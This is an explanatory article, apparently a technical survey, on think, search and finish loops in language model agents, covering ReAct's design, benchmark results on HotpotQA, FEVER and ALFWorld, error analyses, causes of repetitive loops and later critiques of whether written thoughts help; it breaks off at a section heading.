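# Think, search and finish loops in language model agents

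## How a think, search and finish loop works

A language model is a program that continues text. A language model agent puts such a model inside an ordinary computer program, which reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, and adds the results to the model's input. Many question-answering agents need only three kinds of action: think, which writes a note for the model's own use; search, which sends a query to an outside source such as Wikipedia or the web; and finish, which submits an answer and ends the run. The program repeats the cycle until the model finishes or reaches the turn limit.

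The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method named after "reason" and "act". *ReAct* used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. The prompt began with a few example questions that a person had solved by alternating written thoughts with Wikipedia commands and their results. A new question followed, and the model continued in the same format. Many search agents now learn essentially the same loop in training and mark each action with a tag.

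### Context, action, observation, policy

The context is everything the model can read when it makes its next move: the instructions, the question, and whatever has happened so far. An action is the move it makes. An observation is the text that comes back from outside the model. The policy is the rule that turns a context into the next action, and here it is the language model.

In Yao and colleagues' notation, an agent at step $t$ has the context

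$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The policy is $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of each possible next action given that context. So far this would describe almost any agent, including one that plays a board game. What ReAct changes is the set of actions on offer. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the commands that the environment understands, such as a Wikipedia search, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the space of language, meaning every string the model could write. A ReAct agent chooses from the enlarged set

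$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

and an action from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought.

The three actions change the context in very different ways. After a thought $\hat{a}_t$, the new context is $(c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, the old context with the thought appended. Yao and Cao (2022) likewise explain in *ReAct*, the blog post that announced the method, that reasoning doesn't change the external environment and only updates what later steps have to work with. A thought can therefore rearrange information already in the context or recall something the model memorised in training, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither place.

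A search extends the context to $(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, where $o_{t+1}$ is text that the model did not write. That text may be useless, but it stays in the context for the rest of the run because ReAct never removes anything from the context.

Finishing ends the loop, so the agent gets no further context. It can't run another query, and feedback on whether its answer was right comes too late for it to revise the answer.

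*A Survey of Large Language Model Agents for Question Answering* (Yue, 2025) gives a more general version of the loop, with two classes of action, external and internal. The agent starts with only the question in memory and appends the result of every action. Yue's algorithm has no line for stopping, which a working agent needs.

### The loop as a program

Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, released code that runs the loop on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Reduced to its skeleton, and leaving out an extra command for finding a word on the current page, it comes to this:

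```
context = instructions + worked examples + question

repeat up to B times:                      # B is the step budget
    text = model(context)                  # halt before "Observation"
    if text splits into thought and action:
        use both
    else:                                  # malformed output
        thought = first line of text
        action  = model(context + thought) # ask for the action alone

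    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    else if action is search[query]:
        observation = source(query)
    else:                                  # unknown command
        observation = "Invalid action"

    context = context + thought + action + observation

return empty answer                        # budget spent
```

For multi-hop questions, which need facts from two or more documents, the step limit $B$ is 7. Each step consists of a thought, a command and an observation, so the agent can issue at most seven commands.

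The code handles two kinds of bad output. If the model writes a thought without a command, or garbles the layout so that the program can't separate the two, the program keeps the first line as the thought and calls the model again for the command. This uses an extra call but not an extra step. If the model writes a command that doesn't exist, it receives the reply "Invalid action" and uses up the step, but it can then try something else.

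When the budget runs out, the program submits an empty answer for the model. The scoring code scores this as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so an agent on its last step loses nothing by guessing.

The loop depends on the instruction to halt before "Observation". The prompt contains several examples in which an observation follows every command, so without this instruction the model will continue the pattern and invent the search result.

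In question answering, the format also settles when the model thinks, which the notation leaves open. A thought comes before every command, so the model decides only what to write. For tasks with long sequences of simulated physical actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide where to put thoughts.

### The Apple Remote question

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with a question from HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. To answer the question, an agent must name a device, other than the Apple Remote, that can control the program the Apple Remote was originally meant for. The question doesn't name the program, so the agent has to identify it before looking for the device. A search here returns the first five sentences of the article whose title exactly matches the search term or, if there is none, up to five similar titles.

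| Step | Thought, in paraphrase | Command | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the program that the remote was for | Search[Apple Remote] | The opening of the article, which names Front Row, a media program |
| 2 | It's Front Row; find what else controls that | Search[Front Row] | No such page, and a list of similar titles |
| 3 | Not found; try the software page | Search[Front Row (software)] | The opening of the article, which mentions the Apple Remote and the keyboard function keys |
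| 4 | So the answer is the function keys | Finish[keyboard function keys] | Nothing; the run is over |

The search at step 2 probably failed because several things share the name Front Row, and Yao's code treats a Wikipedia page that only lists the meanings of a name as a miss. That makes the failure a little artificial, but both the failure and the fix are typical of agents that use search tools. The agent reads the suggestions, picks the one that fits the question, and searches again with a more exact title.

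The Act-only agent gets the same worked examples with the thoughts deleted. It issues the same three searches in the same order, but then finishes with "yes", which isn't the right kind of answer.

The Act-only agent also recovered from the failed search, so the recovery may not have depended on Thought 3. The agent's prompt may explain why. In one of the six worked examples in Yao's file, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" fails with the same sort of message and is followed by a search for "Adam Clayton Powell (film)". An agent can copy this pattern without writing out any reasoning. The "yes" may also come from the prompt, since the last example ends with that answer.

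The Act-only agent had no step for drawing a conclusion from its three observations. By step 4 the answer was in its context, but the agent still had to identify which program the question was about, find the sentence about controls, and rule out the Apple Remote, which the question excludes. Yao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the final action needs complex reasoning over everything that came before and the model has to do it all at once. They chose this one example to show their method's strengths, and across the whole benchmark ReAct's lead over Act-only was under two percentage points. In Thought 4, the ReAct agent writes out the reasoning, so it only has to copy the answer into the finish command.

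### Thinking without searching, and searching only once

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is the loop without the search action. On the Apple Remote question, the model wrongly states in its first sentence that the remote was for the Apple TV. It then reasons sensibly about what else controls an Apple TV and answers with the iPhone, iPad and iPod Touch. Because the model can't search, no outside information enters the context to contradict the initial mistake.

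Unlike a think, search and finish loop, single-pass retrieval searches only once. In the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the question into a query, fetches some passages, and has the model answer from them. This takes little compute, and it's enough for a question like "when was Apple founded?" It does badly when the right query depends on information that isn't in the question.

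DSPy's *ReAct*, an older documentation page for a library of language model tools, includes a run of the Apple Remote question that shows the problem with searching only once. This version of the loop has only Search and Finish as commands, and it searches by relevance instead of exact title. The agent first searches for the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed to interact with, which is close to what a single-pass system would send. The top three results are about the Apple Remote, the iTunes Remote and the Siri Remote. A passage about the program, Front Row, turns up only after the second query, which the agent could write only because it had learned the name in the first round.

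*ALR²* (2024) reports a related failure on nearly the same question. A model had to extract supporting facts from a long text in one pass and reason from them in a second. It correctly noted that the remote was for Front Row, but it also listed as a fact that the Siri Remote works with the program. It therefore answered "Siri Remote", while the reference answer is the function keys. A loop would have let the model search for evidence on that claim before answering.

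Language models ran their own searches before ReAct. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web using text commands to search, follow links, scroll, quote, and stop browsing to answer. WebGPT already had a limit on actions, and invalid commands counted towards it. Its model wrote no thoughts between commands, and it learned to browse from thousands of human demonstrations, whereas ReAct used six worked examples.

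### Few action types, unlimited arguments

Written as a list of commands, the loop looks like a tiny decision problem. Suppose the agent has only two commands, search and finish, must write a thought before each, and never makes a formatting error. The shape of a run then depends only on when the agent stops. A budget of seven steps allows eight shapes, one for finishing at each step and one for never finishing.

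A search command takes an argument in brackets, which can be any string. Thoughts and final answers can also be any string. Yao's code caps each model call at 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that still allows roughly $10^{470}$ different outputs per call. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so an agent that began from random strings would make no progress. Yao and colleagues note that because language is unlimited, learning to act in this enlarged action space is hard without strong prior knowledge of language. A pretrained model has that knowledge, which is why such a simple loop can work with six examples and no further training.

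Choosing an action type is the smaller part of each decision. Yue emphasizes that ReAct has the model choose both the action and its content, for example that it should search and what it should search for. In practice, the agent repeatedly decides what to ask, whether to ask again when the result is poor, and when to stop. An agent can also take the right types of action in the right order and still fail because their content is wrong.

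The rest of the DSPy run is an example of this. It follows a reasonable sequence of two searches and a finish, with a thought before each, and ends one step earlier than the successful ReAct run. After the first search, the agent correctly names Front Row. Its second query, for devices that can control Front Row, is a good one. In the printed log, the model then appears to continue past its own command and make up search results, including an entry for the Siri Remote, before the program replaces them with real passages. One of the real passages is about the Front Row software. The agent has three of its five steps left, enough to look more closely at Front Row or check whether the Siri Remote works with it. Instead, it finishes by answering that the Apple Remote and the Siri Remote can control Front Row, even though the question excluded the Apple Remote.

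## What ReAct found with three Wikipedia commands

In the 2022 experiments, access to Wikipedia made PaLM-540B better at checking facts but no better at answering multi-hop questions. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA, the source of the Apple Remote question, and on FEVER, a collection of short factual claims. For each claim, the model decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to settle it. The model saw only the question or claim, without the passages containing the evidence, so it had to answer from memory or search Wikipedia.

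### Search, lookup and finish

The Apple Remote run used two of the agent's three commands: `search[entity]`, which returns an article's first five sentences or up to five similar titles, and `finish[answer]`. The third, `lookup[string]`, returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, much like Ctrl+F in a browser.

One of the worked examples in the prompt uses all three commands. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. Searching for "Colorado orogeny" returns the opening of the page, which doesn't mention an eastern sector. Looking up "eastern sector" on the same page finds a sentence about the High Plains. Searching for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name has two meanings, but a search for "High Plains (United States)" gives the elevation as 1,800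 to 7,000 feet. The fifth command, finish, submits that range as the answer.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ReAct's Wikipedia commands were significantly weaker than the search engines of the time, which could already rank passages from anywhere in Wikipedia by how well they matched a query. They wanted to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to find things by reasoning in words about what to look for. This is a sensible way to study reasoning but a poor way to get high scores. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a failure may come from the loop or from the search tool.

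### Four prompts from one set of examples

Yao and colleagues randomly picked six HotpotQA questions and three FEVER claims from the training data. For each, they wrote a trajectory by hand, the full sequence of thoughts, commands and observations leading to the answer. Adding more examples didn't improve the scores.

They then made the competing prompts by cutting parts out of the same trajectories. Removing the thoughts gives the Act-only prompt, removing the commands and observations gives a chain-of-thought prompt, and removing all three leaves standard prompting, which has only questions and answers. Because all the prompts use the same questions, a lucky choice of examples is less likely to explain a difference between the methods. However, the printed chain-of-thought examples condense and reword the ReAct thoughts instead of copying them, and add "Let's think step by step" at the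 front.

A stronger version of chain-of-thought, called self-consistency, samples 21 chains with some randomness and takes the most common answer. It appears in the table as "vote of 21". Two more rows show methods that combine this vote with ReAct, using rules explained below. HotpotQA scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer after minor clean-up, and FEVER scores are the percentage of correct verdicts.

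| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, vote of 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote first, ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best supervised systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points lower than chain-of-thought. It also scored slightly lower than standard prompting, in which PaLM-540B answered directly, without consulting Wikipedia or reasoning about what it found. ReAct did beat Act-only on both collections, by 1.7 and 2.0 points, and this is the comparison relevant to the value of thoughts.

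These gaps are small. On a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, the same PaLM agent scored 29.4, according to Yao's code page, which is two points above its score in the main results and the same as chain-of-thought's score there. The standard error of a score on 500 questions is also about two points, so the results don't reliably show whether ReAct or chain-of-thought is better on HotpotQA, although it's fair to conclude that searching brought no clear benefit there. With GPT-3, ReAct scored about the same on HotpotQA, at 30.4, but only 54 on FEVER, where PaLM scored 62.2 on a sample of the same size.

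The supervised systems scored far higher than all the others. They were also trained on far more examples, roughly 140,000 for HotpotQA and 90,000 for FEVER, according to Yao and colleagues' summary.

On FEVER, ReAct beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the claims, since a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail. One claim says that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The chain-of-thought model reasons that the film is American and came out in 2010, so it accepts the claim. ReAct searches for the title, finds that the film dates from 2007, and rejects the claim. The Act-only agent runs the same search but accepts the claim. A single search is enough here if the model compares the result with the claim. Most HotpotQA questions require the agent to find several things in the right order, which gives it more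 chances to make a mistake.

### What the wrong answers looked like

To see how ReAct and chain-of-thought differed on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 trajectories with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method and labelled all 200 by hand. Hallucination here means made-up facts or reasoning.

| Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among right answers** | | |
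| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Hallucination | 6% | 14% |
| **Among wrong answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Empty or useless search result | 23% | – |
| Hallucination | 0% | 56% |
| Right, but didn't match the reference | 29% | 28% |

(The odd percentages in ReAct's wrong answers can't come from exactly 50 cases, so that group was probably a slightly different size.)

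Searching got rid of most of the made-up facts, but ReAct failed in other ways. Chain-of-thought typically failed by stating something false, which it had no way to check. In one case, the model answered that an organisation in the Bronx first published a journal in 1916, when the reference answer was 1909. ReAct more often failed because it couldn't find the information it needed or made poor use of what it had.

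The label "reasoning error" covers different kinds of failure. In one example, the question is about an actress who appeared in *Hairspray* alongside nine named people, and ReAct's first thought is a plan to search for all nine. That plan can't work with a limit of seven steps, and the show's cast list would have been a better place to start. The label also covers a pattern that Yao and colleagues found often, and only in ReAct, where the model repeats its earlier thoughts and commands and never gets out of the loop.

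ReAct attributes the higher rate of reasoning errors to its format, since a model that has to alternate thoughts, commands and observations is less free to organise its reasoning. That may be right, but the weak search command could also cause some of these errors, because an agent that must guess exact article titles has to do extra reasoning that a better search tool would make unnecessary. The useless searches, which make up 23% of the failures, result even more directly from the interface. In the printed example, the agent searches for "goddess frigg" and gets only a list of titles, one of which is "Frigg".

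The 0% for hallucination comes from only about 50 cases, so the true rate could easily be a few percent. ReAct also hallucinated in 6% of the trajectories that ended in a right answer. One question asks which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. The search for "San Marco" returns an article about a district of Venice, and the search for "About Time" returns nothing. The model then recalls that *About Time* is a 2013 film, concludes that San Marco came first, and is marked correct without having found either game.

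Chain-of-thought's two-point lead disappears if lucky answers don't count. If 94% of ReAct's right answers were sound, it answered about 25.8% of all questions correctly for good reasons. The same calculation gives 25.3% for chain-of-thought. However, the labelled samples of 50 are too small to show that ReAct is ahead.

The last row of the table makes a bigger difference. More than a quarter of the "wrong" answers were acceptable answers in the wrong form, such as "Israeli" where the reference was "Israel-American". Counting them as right would add about 20 points to either method and bring both to nearly 50%. Some reference answers were also out of date. One question was about the size of a hotel that had since grown, and only ReAct found the newer figure, which didn't match the old answer. Exact match therefore understates what these agents could do, and it gives no credit for finding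 newer information, which live search is good at.

### Why the agent repeats itself

Yao and colleagues suspected that the repeated thoughts and commands came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the token with the highest probability. They suggested that a better procedure might help, such as beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and chooses the one most probable as a whole.

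Greedy decoding can't fully explain the repetition. The context grows after every step, so the model never gets exactly the same input twice. For the agent to repeat a command, that command must still be the most likely one after its result has been added to the context.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied a related problem in models that write long chains of thought. They gave competition mathematics problems to several open models and counted how often the models got stuck repeating the same text. All the models looped at low temperature, where decoding is greedy or nearly so, and looped less as the temperature rose. These results support the 2022 guess, but under the same decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues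 conclude that mistakes in what the model has learned are a key cause, and that raising the temperature is a stopgap.

They give a simple account of how this can happen. Suppose that in the training data the writer repeats an earlier step with probability $p$ and otherwise makes the right next move. Suppose also that there are $n$ equally common situations, each with a different right move, and that the model can't tell the situations apart. The best it can do is to give probability $p$ to repeating and

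$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

to each of the possible moves. With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 5$, repeating gets 0.2 and each real move gets 0.16. A greedy model will then repeat itself every time, even though the writer it learned from moved on 80% of the time. A search agent that doesn't know what to look for next may be in a similar position, with many plausible queries sharing the probability and one old query sitting there ready to use. That step is an analogy, since the experiments involved no searching.

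Pipis and colleagues cite earlier work in which beam search also produced repetitive text. This isn't surprising, because beam search favors probable text even more strongly than greedy decoding does.

A further possible cause is the way ReAct keeps its records. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured what happens when a program adds a failed command and its error message to the context, as nearly all agent programs do. Let $c$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the command that fails, and $o$ the error message. The quantity of interest is

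$$G = \log \pi(a \mid c) - \log \pi(a \mid c, a, o)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes that command. If the model learns from the error, the command becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. In all six small models that Gumaan tested, it was negative. With four candidate commands to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one went from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

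When Gumaan replaced the error messages with an acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure, most of the effect remained, so the models weren't simply misreading the errors. About 83% of the effect came from having the command's text in the context, where the model could copy it. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help, but replacing the failed command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

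Deleting the failed attempt altogether was the worst option and made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. A model that decodes greedily will write the same command again when given the same context, so here greedy decoding does contribute to the repeats, as Yao and colleagues suspected.

ReAct appends every command word for word, so the copying explanation could apply to it. But the models in Gumaan's experiments had at most 1.7 billion parameters, making them less than 1/300 the size of PaLM-540B, and their tasks were calling simulated tools and repairing programs. Nobody has shown which of these causes produced the loops in the 2022 runs. Most likely, greedy decoding made the loops worse but was not their only cause.

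### Seven steps, and what to do when they run out

Yao and colleagues stopped the agent after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because allowing more didn't improve the scores. Only 0.84% of the correct HotpotQA trajectories used all seven steps, or about one in 430 of all the questions. On FEVER, 1.33% of the correct trajectories used all five. An agent that was repeating itself would only have used extra steps to repeat itself more. The limit of seven suited this model and interface, and there is no reason to expect the same number to suit others.

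When the agent ran out of steps, it scored zero. Yao and colleagues therefore tried two ways of combining ReAct with the 21-chain vote:

- **ReAct first.** Run ReAct. If it hasn't answered when the steps run out, use the most common answer from the sampled chains of thought.
- **Vote first.** Sample $n$ chains of thought. If the most common answer appears fewer than $n/2$ times, the model probably doesn't know, so run ReAct.

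Both combinations beat ReAct alone and the vote alone on both collections. Running ReAct first scored best on HotpotQA, at 35.1, and voting first scored best on FEVER, at 64.6. With three to five sampled chains, the combinations matched the vote alone with 21.

The ReAct-first rule uses the vote only when ReAct gives no answer, so it can't lower ReAct's score, and the size of the gain roughly indicates how many questions ReAct left unanswered. On HotpotQA the gain was 7.7 points. The vote gets about a third of HotpotQA questions right, so if the unanswered questions were of average difficulty, about 23% of ReAct's runs ended without an answer. Those questions were probably harder than average, which would make the share higher. On FEVER the gain was 1.1 points, and the same calculation gives about 2%. Running out of steps probably caused a large share of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA but few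 on FEVER, where a claim usually takes fewer searches to check.

This also explains why the better rule differs between the two collections. HotpotQA had many missing answers to fill in, while FEVER had so few that it was more useful to send the doubtful claims to Wikipedia. The vote-first rule relies on disagreement between the model's samples to detect uncertainty, so it won't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

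### Training smaller models on the trajectories

So far the models had learned the loop only from a few examples in the prompt. When the smaller models PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, were prompted this way, ReAct did worse on HotpotQA than standard prompting, chain-of-thought and Act-only. Yao and colleagues think it was too hard for these models to learn both reasoning and acting from six examples.

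The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller models, training them further to change their weights. Writing thousands of trajectories by hand would have been slow, so they had PaLM-540B generate them with the ReAct prompt and kept 3,000 that ended in the right answer. They prepared training data for the other three methods in the same way. Fine-tuning moved ReAct from worst to best of the four methods. The fine-tuned PaLM-8B agent beat all four prompted methods on PaLM-62B, and the fine-tuned PaLM-62B agent beat all four on PaLM-540B, a model almost nine times its size.

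Act-only also benefited, and both search methods ended up well ahead of standard prompting and chain-of-thought. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on questions and answers mostly memorises facts, some of them false, that are of little use for the next question, while one trained on search trajectories learns how to look things up, which carries over to new questions. Consistent with this, the search methods kept improving over 4,000 training steps of 64 trajectories each, or about 85 passes through the 3,000 trajectories. The methods without search got worse soon after training began, and their runs stopped at 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

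Keeping only the trajectories with right answers is easy because no one has to read the reasoning, but it also keeps runs like the one about San Marco, which reached the right answer by steps that made no sense. If the hand labels are representative, about 6% of the training trajectories were of this kind, which was evidently few enough for the method to work.

ReAct did much better on HotpotQA after the model was fine-tuned on the loop, even with the same poor search tool. Its earlier scores were therefore low partly because the model had to learn the loop from a prompt.

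### The same loop on newer models

PaLM-540B's scores are a poor guide to what a prompted loop can do now. In *Learn to Memorize*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a ReAct agent over all of Wikipedia with only two commands, one to search for a keyword and one to submit an answer. A successful search returned the full article rather than five sentences. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and every observation kept in the context, the agent scored 34.5% exact match on HotpotQA's hard questions and 48.6% on its medium ones. Oddly, it scored only 36.5% on the easy ones. Most of these scores are above the 2022 figure, but not by a large margin.

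In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models in a prompted ReAct loop on 200 HotpotQA questions, ten times per question. The agents had three commands, which searched for titles by keyword, fetched the text under a title, and submitted the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered 81.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 79.6%. Llama 3.1 70B, a much smaller open model from 2024, answered 73.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.2%. The agents took between 4 and 5.5 steps on average, about as few as in 2022.

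Greedy decoding didn't obviously harm these agents. On 20 of the questions, Mehta compared temperature 0 with two higher settings, and no model's accuracy changed by more than two points. An agent that often got stuck repeating itself at temperature 0 would have shown a larger difference, though the comparison didn't test repetition directly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 81.5% and ReAct's 27.4% are not directly comparable. Mehta's agents searched ten supplied paragraphs, two of which held the evidence, while the 2022 agent had to search all of Wikipedia. Mehta's marking was also more lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so a long reply that mentioned the right name could pass. Under exact match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 43.6%. The fairest 2022 figure to compare with its 81.5% is probably the rough 50% that ReAct reaches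 when acceptable answers in the wrong form count as correct, although the newer agent still had the easier search.

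## Whether the think step causes the gain: ALFWorld and Anthropic's think tool

A thought changes only the context, so it can help only if the model then chooses better commands. On HotpotQA, adding thoughts to the Act-only loop raised the score by less than two points. The gain was much larger in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, but researchers have since disputed whether the thoughts caused it.

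### The household game

An ALFWorld player gets a task, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet, and types commands like `go to cabinet 1`. The game replies with what the player can now see. The six task types are putting an object somewhere, doing the same after cleaning, heating or cooling it, examining an object under a lamp, and putting two objects somewhere. A household can have more than 50 locations, and the player sees what is in a place only after going there, so the player spends much of the game searching. A thought is a line that starts with "think:", and the program replies "OK" to it.

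Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games for each task type. Each prompt contained two of the three, and using every ordered pair gave six prompts per type. The examples included thoughts about how to split the goal into parts, which parts were done, and where an object was likely to be. The Act-only prompts used the same games with the thoughts deleted. PaLM-540B then played 134 new games.

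| Prompt | Average success | Best of six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| Thoughts that only restate feedback | 48% | 53% |
| Act-only | not given | 45% |

Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best Act-only prompt. ReAct's relative gain over Act-only averaged 62% across the six prompts, which puts the Act-only average at about 35%. In one Act-only game, the agent kept issuing commands as if a pepper shaker were in a sink, even after the game had shown that it wasn't.

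The 26-point gap between the best prompts may slightly overstate ReAct's advantage. Yao and colleagues also list the best score for each task type. The six Act-only scores average 64%, far above the best single prompt's 45%, so they must come from different prompts for different task types. ReAct's six best scores average 75%, so choosing the prompt separately for each task type cuts the gap to about 11 points. On tasks with two objects, both methods score 41%.

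The middle row of the table is a control that imitates Inner Monologue, an earlier robot-control system, by restricting the thoughts to the state of the game and what the agent still has to do for the current goal. The agent still writes plenty of text, but it doesn't break down the goal or reason about where things are usually kept. This version did worse than ReAct on five of the six task types, so for PaLM the content of the thoughts probably mattered, not just the chance to write more.

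The Act-only agent writes no thoughts, but its prompt also lacks the advice that a person wrote into ReAct's examples, such as where to look for a spray bottle. Either difference could explain Act-only's lower score.

### When a perfect agent would never think

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, explain mathematically how an action with no outside effect can be worth taking. They describe the agent's situation by the state of the world $s$ and a thought state $\tau$, which for a language model is roughly what it has written so far. An ordinary action can change $s$ and earn a reward, while a thought changes only $\tau$, earns no reward, and takes up a step.

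Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the reward the agent can expect from here on, with each step of delay multiplying it by a discount $\gamma$ below 1. If a thought moves the agent from $\tau$ to $\tau'$, then thinking first is worth

$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau')$$

A perfect agent would never do this, because it could immediately do whatever it was going to do after thinking and avoid the delay. But an imperfect agent might act badly in $\tau$ and well in $\tau'$. Hanna and Corrado prove that if one round of improvement makes an agent switch from acting to thinking, then $v(s,\tau')$ must have been greater than $v(s,\tau)$, meaning the agent could already act better after the thought than before it.

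Their example is a row of ten positions with a goal at one end. The agent has two thought states, one that makes it walk away from the goal and one that makes it walk towards the goal. After one round of improvement, the agent switches its thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it skips the thought when it is near the goal, and after ten it never thinks.

This model leaves out the use of thoughts as notes, because its agent always sees the full state of the world, whereas an ALFWorld agent has to keep track of where it has been. But the theory explains why a thought that helps PaLM might not help another language model, and why an agent might rely on thoughts less after practising a task.

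### Moving the thoughts, or filling them with nothing

The main challenge to ReAct's explanation comes from Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They ran ALFWorld with newer models and changed the examples in the prompt in various ways. Some of the changes affected the thoughts:

- They moved all the guidance in an example into one long thought at the start. "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle". A second version also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases like "the object".
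- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- They reversed the order of the sentences within each thought.
- They added two commands that fail, with the game's reply "Nothing happens". In the printed excerpt, a failed command takes the place of a thought. Another version followed each failure with a thought explaining it.

The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude Opus were tested on 60, ten of each type, to save money. The table gives the percentage of games won.

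| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Guidance first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Guidance first, no names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failures explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

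Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts makes ReAct work. The evidence on placement is fairly good for the GPT models, since all three did better with the guidance first, by 17 to 20 points. But these agents still think by writing one plan at the start of the game and then acting on it, so the result is evidence against spreading the thoughts out, not against having them. ALFWorld also suits this approach because every game of a given type needs much the same plan, such as finding the object, taking it and putting it somewhere.

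The conclusion doesn't hold for Claude Opus. Its drop from 56.6% to 50% with the guidance first is four games out of 60, which could easily be chance. Its drop to 30% with placebo thoughts is 16 games, which is unlikely to be chance. For this model, the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered a lot.

A later version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds an Act-only prompt as the missing comparison. It also adds a newer release of GPT-4.

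| Model | Act-only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4, newer release | 70.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 |

Thoughts went with higher scores in two models and lower scores in the other two. Only GPT-4's difference is clearly too large to be chance, and it is enormous. Without thoughts, GPT-4 did about as well as PaLM's best ReAct prompt. (GPT-3.5-Instruct's ReAct score was 44.7 in the 2024 version, which would leave it with no real difference either way. The printed confidence intervals are also too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude Opus, because their widths fit 100 games and not 60.)

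It isn't clear why thoughts hurt GPT-4 so much. The newer release scored 36.6 with placebo thoughts but 60 with the failure examples. It did badly whether the thoughts were sensible or empty, and much better with the two prompts that had few or no thoughts, so the problem seems to be the format more than the quality of the reasoning. For instance, each thought takes up a turn and may interrupt a sequence of commands that the model would otherwise have copied correctly.

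Bad reasoning can also hurt an agent's performance. Bhambri and colleagues print the thoughts from a game in which an agent has to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent finds the pencil but writes that shelf 1 is empty, so it needs another shelf. It rejects shelf 2 because a mug is on it. After several more tries, it decides that it can't put the pencil anywhere in the room. An agent given the guidance first wrote one plan and won the same game.

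In GPT-3.5-Instruct's runs, 40% of the commands that came straight after a thought were invalid, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was about 80%. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can't put their thoughts into practice. The evidence is weaker without the rate for commands that didn't follow a thought, which might have been just as high.

Some of the failures had little to do with planning. GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, won no games under any prompt because it wrote its reasoning in front of its commands, in a format the program couldn't read.

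Bhambri and colleagues also tested WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Yao and colleagues had reported success rates of 40% for ReAct and 30.1% for Act-only. In the new runs, every model scored 8% or less under every prompt, which makes the prompts hard to compare. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen shopping requests resembled the examples less than the original requests did. That seems doubtful, since Yao and colleagues used a single example for 500 requests, and it can't have closely resembled many of them.

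### Examples from the wrong task

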